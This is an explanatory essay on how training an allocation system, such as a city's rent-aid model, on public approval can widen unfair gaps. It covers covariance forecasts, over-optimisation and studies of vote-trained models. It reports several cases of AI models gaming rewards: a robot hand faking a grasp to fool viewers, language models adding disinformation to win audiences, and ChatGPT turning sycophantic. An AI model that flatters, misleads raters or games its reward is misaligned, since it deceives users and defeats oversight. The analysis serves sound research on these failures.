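Sometimes a trust score mainly measures people's trust in the institution that runs the system, rather than in the system itself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on child-welfare algorithms which found that people's general distrust of the child-welfare system affected how fair they thought the process was. A city's score could likewise fall because of a housing scandal unrelated to grant allocation.

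### What a low override rate can mean

Caseworkers know more about rent aid than most survey respondents, so their agreement seems a reasonable sign of quality. But suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations a month, and staff at each reject 20.

| | Accurate system, careful staff | Poor system, rushed staff | Accurate system, staff with other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
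| Wrong ones that staff reject | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right ones that staff reject | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 180 | 40 |

If a share $e$ of recommendations is wrong, and staff reject a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones, the override rate is

$$eh + (1-e)f.$$

The operator observes the total but not $e$, $h$ or $f$, so it can't tell from the rate alone which of these offices it is running.

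Staff may accept a wrong recommendation because they don't have time to question it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier studies of this bias and report that complex tasks and time pressure may make it worse. If the city gave each caseworker twice as many files, the override rate could fall, and a system rewarded for low overrides would appear to have improved.

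Staff may also accept recommendations to protect themselves. Albright, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms judges less if they were following the algorithm. A caseworker who worries about blame might approve a doubtful refusal for the same reason, and the agreement would then be poor evidence that the refusal was right.

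Some staff do catch mistakes, though. The best evidence comes from a technical fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which also tested the eviction model. Hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool gives most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest-risk calls, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

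Unusually, these workers knew what the caller had told them and could look up the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, attributes their better decisions partly to this access to correct information. Caseworkers who see only a recommendation and a short summary would be much less likely to notice the same fault. The hotline result therefore supports giving staff the full file, but it doesn't justify treating a low override rate as proof of accuracy where staff don't have that file.

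Staff can also be better at catching some mistakes than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study in which human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences but to discount mistakenly harsh ones. An office whose staff behave this way could have a moderate override rate and still let through nearly all of its errors in one direction.

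A high override rate does not show that the recommendations are bad, either. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores influenced sentences, but judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested that they had other objectives. The tool produced no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, so a court's override rate could rise even if the tool remained as accurate as before.

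In some jobs, staff are supposed to disagree with the tool sometimes. The Allegheny County score estimates the risk to a child, but workers also have to consider what the caller said, whether the county has investigated recently and what resources it has. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker can trust the score and still have a good reason not to follow it. The same would be true of a caseworker who knows a family has just received help from a charity.

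For a fairness objective, it matters most whether staff override the system more often for one group than another. In slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. If caseworkers were similarly quicker to reject recommended grants to B households, a system could reduce its override rate by recommending fewer of those grants. Rewarding it for low overrides would then train it to copy the caseworkers' bias. This concern has some basis in practice, since the operators of the immigration detention tool edited its rules in response to officers' dissent. Staff don't always behave this way. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial and socioeconomic disparities. An operator would have to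 compare override rates by group to find out how its own staff behave, and even equal rates could conceal different kinds of mistake.

### Harms that the criterion leaves out

Approval, trust and overrides still deserve some attention because the missed-need rate leaves out a lot. Under that measure, a grant counts as a success even if the money arrives after the family has lost its home, or if the application process was humiliating. A household in that position might well give the city a deservedly low rating.

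The missed-need rate also leaves out households that never apply. In Allegheny County's eviction trial, most of the high-risk tenants who went on to use homelessness services had never applied. Distrust may be one reason people in need don't apply. If so, a trust survey that included non-applicants might reveal a problem that no audit of refusals could.

People may also object to how a system makes decisions, even when its error rates are equal. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study rejected the bail model almost unanimously once they saw that it used race and gender. A rent-aid system could rely on race and still have the same missed-need rate in both groups, so a city that monitored only that rate would miss a practice most residents might consider wrong. Overrides can also reveal problems that this rate misses. A cluster of them in cases with missing data might lead the city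 to a faulty database long before its reviewers had checked enough refusals to find the problem.

Much of this information is in the reasons people give and the cases they complain about, and the operator loses it by averaging everything into one score. A household that objects to a late payment lowers the approval rate as much as one that objects to a correct refusal.

Even average approval might respond strongly to unfairness if people could see it. The survey example assumes that households judge only their own result. If the city instead published its missed-need rates, and every respondent knew that it was refusing half of the B households in need, only 54 of the 1,380 approving respondents (about 4%) would have to change their minds to erase the gain in measured approval.

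Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many more might do so. Bias lowered their participants' ratings of the algorithm by about 38% as much as being failed by it did. If that ratio applied to the 60-point difference between households with and without a grant, knowing about the gap would lower the city's approval by around 23 points. This is a crude comparison between a rating scale and a yes-or-no question, and the experiment's error rates differed from those in the example. But the 300-grant move gained only 3.2 points, so even a much weaker reaction would make it unpopular.

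A B household knows only that the city refused its own application. It cannot know that half of the households in its position were refused, and neither can the city until it checks its refusals. When people do suspect a pattern, they can oppose it effectively. Wang and colleagues give the example of St. Paul, Minnesota, where a public outcry over possible bias against children of colour stopped an algorithm for predicting juvenile delinquency.

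## Working out which way the reward will pull

A gap in missed-need rates stays hidden until somebody checks refusals, and by then the city may have trained its system on public approval for months. Before training, though, the city can score past decisions for both approval and fairness to estimate whether an approval reward will widen or narrow the gap.

### The covariance theorem

The calculation uses a theorem that Shapira and colleagues proved in order to explain why language models agree with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues don't apply the theorem to unfairness, but it holds for any bounded measure of behaviour.

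Let $x$ be the month's applications and $y$ one way of allocating the 4,000 grants. Before training on approval, the system chooses $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. After ideal training on a reward $r$ at pressure $\beta$, the probability is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right].$$

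This is the earlier reweighting rule, with $Z$ as the rescaling factor. Now let $g$ measure how unfair an allocation is. It could be 1 if the allocation favours group A by more than the 3-point tolerance and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$, and subtracting the average before training leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

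A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Since $Z$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether training makes unfair allocations more or less common. Everything on the right-hand side describes the system before training, so the city can calculate it in advance.

If the pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$. Because this measure is yes-or-no, unfair allocations then become more common if they earn more approval on average than the others, and less common if they earn less.

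### A worked case

Suppose the city always uses whichever kind of allocation the system gives the higher probability, and at launch that is an even one. Training tries out other allocations too. Of all those the system might choose, 10% are tilted towards A, and these earn an approval of 0.81 against 0.78 for the rest. (Measured approval rose by about that much when 300 grants moved to the group that answers surveys more often.)

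At a pressure of 20, each tilted allocation gains weight by a factor of $e^{20 \times 0.03} = 1.82$ relative to an even one. The tilted share becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1.82}{0.1 \times 1.82 + 0.9} = 16.8\%.$$

| Pressure | Share if tilted allocations earn 0.03 more | Weak-pressure estimate | Share if they earn 0.03 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 37% | 0.6% |

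The values for these pressures are large because approval is measured from 0 to 1, so one unit of reward is the difference between universal disapproval and universal approval. If approval were measured in percentage points, the same pressures would be 0.2 and 1.

The weak-pressure estimate is good at a pressure of 20 but far too low at 100, because drift speeds up as pressure rises. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate of change at any pressure equals the covariance of $g$ and $r$ in the system at that pressure. In this example, the tilted share grows by 0.27 percentage points per unit of pressure at the start and by 0.75 points when it reaches one half, at a pressure of about 73. A city that looked only at the allocations it used would see even ones below that pressure and tilted ones above it.

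The starting share of tilted allocations also matters. If only 1% of the possible allocations were tilted, a pressure of 100 would raise their share to 17%. If none were, their share would stay at zero, because zero times any weight is zero.

### Keeping the best-rated candidate

An operator who generates $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward gets a similar result. Let $U$ be the share of the system's possible allocations that score no higher than a given one. Provided that no two candidates tie, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in unfairness is exactly

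$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right).$$

In the rent-aid example, the best candidate is tilted whenever at least one of the $N$ candidates is. The probability of this is $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 19% with two candidates and 65% with ten.

This formula uses only the ranking of the candidates. If the scores were exact, an approval gap of 0.001 would therefore have the same effect as one of 0.03, whereas in training, a gap of 0.001 would barely matter at these pressures. In practice, random variation in ratings would often hide it. Still, a city that tests many versions and keeps the most popular can't assume that a small difference in approval will have a small effect.

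Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on language models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. They then had another model write $N$ replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Agreement with the mistake rose with $N$ on the prompts where endorsing replies had scored higher, and fell where they had scored lower.

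Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. They produced the two sets of replies by giving the model different instructions, which may have changed its tone as well as its answer, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for encouraging language. The scores still correctly predicted the direction of change.

### Winning more comparisons is not enough

When a reward model learns from comparisons, counting how often the unfair option wins can wrongly predict which way the reward will pull.

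Suppose 90% of tilted allocations each beat an even allocation in 60% of comparisons, and the other 10% lose 99% of the time. Tilted allocations then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the usual method scores each allocation by the logarithm of its odds of winning, which is 0.41 for a 60% win rate and −4.6 for a 1% win rate. Tilted allocations therefore score 0.09 lower than even ones on average, and weak pressure from the reward would make them rarer. Because the overall win rate doesn't show this, the city has to examine the scores themselves.

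Who compares the replies may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that a reward model will favour agreement more strongly if the people who write the prompts also judge the replies, because they may believe the mistakes in their own prompts. Households that rate decisions on their own applications are in a similar position, and their personal interest in the decision is even more obvious.

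### Rare allocations with very high approval

Average approval can also be misleading when pressure is strong, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives disproportionate weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of drift reverses as pressure grows. In a hypothetical rent-aid version, every even allocation earns 0.78, while 99% of tilted allocations earn 0.76 and 1% earn 0.90. The tilted allocations average about 0.76, so weak pressure reduces their share. It falls from 10% to 7.9% at a pressure of 20, rises back above 10% at about 32, and exceeds 99% at 100.

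Only one in a thousand of the system's original allocations was both tilted and highly popular. An operator who tested the reward at low pressure would see the gap shrink and might conclude that more pressure would shrink it further.

### Forecasts in real training runs

The theorem assumes an ideal optimiser, but real training takes many small steps and stops early. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how well the covariance works under real training. They edited a reward model so that it rewarded features such as headings, bullet points and closing summaries more or less. They then forecast how a small language model's writing would change, and fixed all the forecasts before starting any of their 54 training runs.

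The forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes on which the six starting models agreed. They also explained 82% of the variation in how far headings, bullet points and length changed after 200 steps. A more obvious method, deleting a feature from a reply and measuring how far the score drops, explained 50%. It failed mainly on length, where it explained 7%, because the edited models also rewarded the longer replies in which headings tend to appear. A city that measured only how much approval one extra grant earns could similarly miss the effect of other things that tend to come with grants.

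The theorem predicted the size of the changes less reliably than their direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that, at the pressure they used, the model moved only a fifth to a quarter as far as the weak-pressure formula implies for ideal training. Direction is easier to predict because the first steps of training follow the same covariance, however far training eventually goes. The same mathematics describes natural selection, in which a trait spreads if individuals with more of it tend to have more offspring.

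The forecasts could also become unreliable as training went on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the covariance to rank six of their edits by how they would affect the gap between the reward model's score and the verdict of stronger models. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30 but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200, when the order had roughly reversed. When they replaced the reward model with better ones, which is a more common change in practice, the predicted order held throughout. They suspect that the reversal happened because some edits moved the model much further from its starting point, so a covariance measured there no longer applied. They tested only one small model and one family of reward models, so a city can learn little from the 30-step limit itself. But the reversal suggests that the city should repeat the calculation as training proceeds.

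Their method calculates the covariance with the change in reward, not with the whole reward. A city that already trains its rent-aid system on fairness and now wants to add approval should therefore take its current system as the starting point and score only the change. If the city also reduces the weight on fairness to make room for approval, the score should include that reduction.

They also calculate the covariance among alternative replies to the same prompt, as the theorem requires. This suggests a second possible reason, besides competition between the two rewards, why rewarding hearts made Meta's chatbot less helpful. Some conversations may lead to both more hearts and more helpful replies, so hearts and helpfulness could be positively correlated across conversations even if, within each one, the replies that won hearts were less helpful. The city should likewise compare different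 allocations of the same month's grants, because a comparison of January with July would also reflect everything else that changed.

### Over-optimisation curves

Even when the covariance initially has the right sign, the benefit of a reward may not last. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised against the small models, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

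When the researchers kept the best of $n$ candidates, the large model's score followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting behaviour, the score is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the small reward model. The peak comes at $d = a/2b$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The researchers fitted the curve using up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$, which bends downwards more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn straight from preferences without a separate reward model.

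Optimising an imperfect reward does not always do harm. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward that overstates the true value of every output by the same amount still ranks the outputs perfectly, so choosing the best-scoring ones does no damage. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls over-optimisation a "structural guarantee" when a reward compresses a richer goal into a simpler one, which is too strong if it means that every imperfect reward eventually does harm. *Optimizing the Score* also lists four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Which one occurs depends on whether the reward's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

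How far an operator can safely push also depends on how much feedback the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL distance. They checked the dependence on $M$ by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. The formula fitted well, though for the smallest reward models $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted distance should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since going further risks over-optimisation.

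Collecting more ratings would help a city's reward model predict approval, which is a different problem from keeping allocations fair. In these experiments, the "true" score is the verdict of the simulated raters. The equivalent in rent aid is the approval that households would actually express, so the curve doesn't measure fairness. If the households who answer approve more of tilted allocations, a better reward model will reward the tilt more reliably. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its design leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what people want.

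### When the system changes its raters

The theorem also assumes the reward is fixed, meaning that the same allocation would earn the same approval before and after training. This assumption can fail if the system influences the people who rate it.

The reward can stay fixed, as assumed, even when a system fools its raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Viewers who couldn't see the difference would have approved of the trick just as readily before training, so the reward was the same throughout. A covariance calculated before training could therefore have revealed the problem, if the robot had already produced the trick occasionally and somebody had checked whether it was really holding the ball.

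The prediction can fail if raters change their minds. Tilted allocations might start out earning 0.75 against 0.78 for even ones, so the theorem predicts that they will become rarer. But the system also writes the decision letters, and over a year those letters might persuade respondents that stable, long-term tenants deserve priority. If most of those tenants are in group A, approval of tilted allocations might rise to 0.81. The approval gap would then be positive, and the city's original calculation, though correct at the time, would give the wrong direction.

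A system can also change who answers the survey. If B households that are refused grants stop answering, moving grants to A raises measured approval more, even though nobody has changed their opinion. At the response rates in the earlier survey example, each grant moved adds a net 0.18 approving answers. If B's response rate fell from 10% to 5%, each grant moved would add 0.21.

The experiments on over-optimisation provide little evidence about this, because a simulated rater that never learns can't be persuaded. The 2022 researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the measure and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Results from a fixed set of raters can't establish how large the effect would be in a benefits office. The city can at least check for it by asking a group who have had no contact with the system to rate the same allocations at launch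 and a year later.

### Pandering

Economists have studied a similar problem in people who need public approval to keep their jobs. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) describes two opposing effects of making officials stand for re-election. The public can discipline officials and remove bad ones, but officials may also follow public opinion against their better judgement and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities.

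A simple calculation shows when the temptation wins. An official knows that the unpopular option is right. Doing the right thing is worth $v$ to her, and staying in office is worth $w$. There is a probability $q$ that voters will find out which option was right before they vote, and they re-elect her only if they believe that she chose correctly. The popular option gives her $(1-q)\,w$ on average, and the right one gives her $v + q\,w$. She panders if

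$$(1 - 2q)\,w > v.$$

If a politician values office twice as much as doing the right thing, she panders whenever the voters' chance of finding out is below 25%. Once that chance reaches 50%, she never panders, however much she wants to stay in office.

Later knowledge can work the same way for an approval reward. By the rough estimate from the previous section, learning about a large gap would reduce approval by 23 points. If a fraction $q$ of respondents knew about the gap when they gave their ratings, a tilted allocation would earn about $0.81 - 0.23q$. That falls below 0.78 once $q$ exceeds 13%, and the reward would then favour even allocations. But the new knowledge can't affect the reward if the city publishes its audit after it has collected the ratings, or keeps using a reward model trained on last year's answers.

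Publicity doesn't always restrain politicians. *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics* (Maskin and Tirole, 2014) models an official who spends money on interest groups to signal that she shares their concerns. If voters don't know how inclined she is to spend in general, making the effect on the deficit visible enough can lead her to hold back. If they already know, pandering makes the deficit worse. Transparency in this model works through the official's concern for her reputation. A rent-aid system has no such concern, so publicity can only help by changing the ratings.

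Another difference is that the official understands which option is right and rejects it, while the system may have no information about need among refused households. Asking the system to explain its choices might therefore not reveal anything like pandering.

*The Politician and the Judge* also covers when society should leave decisions to officials who don't face re-election, whom Maskin and Tirole call judges. A city faces a smaller version of that choice when it decides who checks its fairness figures. If the reviewers' jobs depend on the approval rating, they have the same reason to pander as the official has.

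### The check before launch

The city can turn the theorem into a test that needs no training run.

1. Take the application lists from the past 12 months and have the current system produce several allocations for each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest about 16 samples per prompt.
2. Calculate the approval reward that each allocation would earn, with the weight it would have in training.
3. Calculate each allocation's missed-need rate in A and in B, using audited refusals to estimate who was in need.
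4. For each month, calculate the covariance between the reward and each group's missed-need rate. Then average over the months.
5. Repeat the calculation with $e^{\beta r}$ in place of $r$, at the pressure the city plans to use, and divide by $Z$.

A system based on a fixed points table produces only one allocation per month, so the city can vary the points slightly to get others to compare. The city has no ratings for allocations that never happened, but it can use its logged decisions to estimate how often households with and without grants in each group respond and approve, then use those rates to predict the approval of any allocation. If the city plans to train on a reward model, it should use that model's scores instead.

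Separate figures for each group show who would gain and who would lose. Suppose each tilted allocation in the worked case moves 300 grants. At a pressure of 20, the weak-pressure estimate is that the missed-need rate will rise by 1.6 points in B and fall by 0.4 points in A, averaged over the allocations the system might choose. The estimated change in the gap is the difference between these two changes, 2 points.

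With 16 allocations for each of 12 months, the city would have 192, of which about 19 would be tilted. If approval varies between allocations of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.05, the margin of error on the 0.03 approval gap is about 0.024, which is just small enough to establish the direction. But 192 allocations are far too few to rule out the rare, highly popular ones that can reverse it. A sample of that size would miss a one-in-a-thousand allocation 83% of the time, so the city should also search for such cases, for instance by generating many more candidates and auditing the few with the highest predicted approval.

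A statistically clear result can still be wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues forecast the gap between the reward model and the stronger judges. Of the 23 forecasts that were clearly above or below zero, 20 had the right sign early in training.

If the covariance shows that the gap would widen, the city can leave approval out of training or add a penalty to the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would keep the gap from widening. If the direction is unclear, the city can train briefly at low pressure and then repeat the calculation on the resulting system.

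## What happened when systems were trained on votes and ratings

A check before launch can only predict how an approval reward will change a system's behavior, but researchers have trained systems on votes and ratings and measured the results. OpenAI has also described a ChatGPT update that went wrong after the company added a reward based on user votes. The outcomes depended heavily on whose approval counted and what those people could see. In one experiment, training on votes helped the poorer players, who outnumbered the richer one. In others, it made models more likely to mislead their audience, or to harm a few users while treating everyone else well.

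### Votes and minorities

The most encouraging result comes from an online investment game. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, put people in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, the fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back. After ten rounds under each of two rules, the players voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for more money.

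An AI system designed one of the rules. Training it on live votes would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers built simulated players from earlier games and rewarded the system for winning their votes. They then tested its rule with real people, comparing it with three other rules, each based on a familiar idea of justice.

| Rival rule | What each player gets back | Votes for the AI's rule |
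|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | An equal share of the fund | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times their own contribution | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | A share based on the fraction of their coins they put in | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |

The AI's rule favoured players who started with less, although nobody had told the system to reduce inequality. It also paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half their coins. People apparently like a rule that punishes freeloading. A city that has promised to allocate aid by need should be wary of this, because the households that look most deserving to the public may not be the ones in greatest need.

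The game helped the poorer players because they held three of the four votes and an extra coin did more to win each of their votes. People in pilot games had voted mainly on the ratio of their payout to their starting coins, so the researchers made the simulated players vote that way. One extra coin adds 0.5 to this ratio for a player who starts with 2 coins, but only 0.1 for a player who starts with 10. If a simulated player is undecided between two rules, an extra coin from one rule raises the chance that they vote for it from 50% to 67% if they started with 2 coins, and to 53% if they started with 10.

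The rent-aid example has neither feature. Group B provides only 100 of the 1,700 survey answers from households in need (6%), and a grant raises approval by the same amount in both groups.

The richer player was also in a minority, but the others depended on that player's contributions. Koster and colleagues trained a second system on simulated players that acted only to maximise their own winnings. When starting coins were unequal, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. Real players in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2% of all participants preferred the first system's rule. B households have no such leverage, because if the city refuses them and they stop answering the survey, measured approval goes up.

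The AI's rule did less well in the most unequal games, where it won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The liberal egalitarian rule also compensates for a poor start, so this result doesn't mean that players had turned against equality.

Players could also see what everyone contributed and received, whereas a rent-aid applicant sees only their own result. Koster and colleagues warn that in other settings, a system that maximises votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest building protection for minorities into the reward, much as many countries write it into law.

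People might not have done the job more fairly. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. When 244 new players tried both the human referees and the AI's rule, 62.4% preferred the AI's rule. The human referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributing generously from the few coins they had.

A system may serve a minority better if it asks for the minority's objections. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system to write statements that small groups, usually of five people, would endorse. Each member first gave a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted candidate statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose among them in a simulated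 election that gave every member an equal vote. The members ranked the resulting statements and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions.

To measure how much influence minority opinions had, the researchers placed each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. The minority averaged 29% of a group, and the first statements sat 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's. After the criticism, the statements sat 36% of the way.

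Members also preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they read last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which only some of the new statements reflected the criticisms. Members ranked the ones that did higher, so in this case responding to criticism increased both approval and the minority's influence.

A statement can accommodate both sides, but a grant that goes to an A household can't also go to a B household. The minority in these discussions was whoever disagreed on that question, and its members might be in the majority on the next, whereas B households are in the minority every month. Tessler and colleagues report the weights for a system already trained on endorsement, so the figures don't establish whether that training helped or hurt minorities. Outside raters found no significant difference between the system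 and human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view.

Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, in 29 to 32% of discussions compared with 20 to 26%, depending on the set of participants. The researchers found no sign that statements leaning towards the majority had caused this.

### Approval and truthfulness

Neither experiment tested whether a system followed a rule set by its operator. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer by telling language models to be truthful and then rewarding them for winning over an audience.

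El and Zou used two fairly small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source, though for posts they also asked for the most likes. A third model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

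Training generally made the messages more popular. Qwen's posts gained the most, beating the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, winning 50.1% of the time with the first method and 50.5% with the second.

El and Zou then used another model to check the messages for several kinds of misconduct.

| Share of messages with the problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
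|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
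| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models. In the other two, disinformation in Llama's posts fell by up to 29% even as the posts became more popular. So an approval reward doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation. In absolute terms, Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. That is a serious increase, but at least 95% of the posts still passed the check.

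The paper's abstract makes some of the trade-offs look worse by combining results from different systems. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on choices alone and the second from Llama trained on comments as well. In the choices-only version, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, or about one more pitch in 1,024. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

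Many of the smaller increases could be due to chance. If we treat the messages as independent, the margin of error on the rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts is about 1.5 percentage points, well below the measured rise of 3.1. For its campaign statements, the margin is about 2.1 points, which is more than the largest rise of 1.5. El and Zou scored every set of messages three times, but this only tests the consistency of the checking model, not how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Most of the rates rose, which still suggests a real tendency, though the comparisons aren't independent because both training methods share the same starting figures.

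The results also depended on the audience. Some of the 20 characters came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead described the audience by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose only when the model also trained on comments, from 2.70% to 4.79%. The untrained model's rate had been 1.66% in the first set of experiments, so a difference of about one point can arise without any training on approval.

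The checks were narrow. A post counted as disinformation if it contained figures that weren't in the source, so posts that misled readers in other ways could pass. Populist language isn't necessarily dishonest, since some candidates really are populists.

El and Zou also showed 38 real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained on choices and comments. The participants preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This supports using a simulated audience to predict approval, but El and Zou didn't test whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

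They also didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, so they can't fully separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training. This could matter, because misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose even though the audience liked the pitches hardly any better than before.

If approval did cause the increase in false claims, one likely reason is that the simulated audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A shopper who likes silicone would choose that pitch. El and Zou suggest that real users may know enough to penalise some false claims.

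OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT users that, by its own account, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The reward for thumbs-up votes was one of several changes in the update. OpenAI says that it often tests small changes separately before combining them, and that each of these had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

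A made-up example shows how two safe-looking changes can do this. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main reward and 3 points higher on user approval. If one change gives approval 25% of the total weight, the flattering reply still comes out behind:

$$0.25 \times 3 - 0.75 \times 2 = -0.75.$$

If a second change raises the share to 50%, the flattering reply is 0.5 points ahead. Training would then favour it, even though neither change alone would have had that effect.

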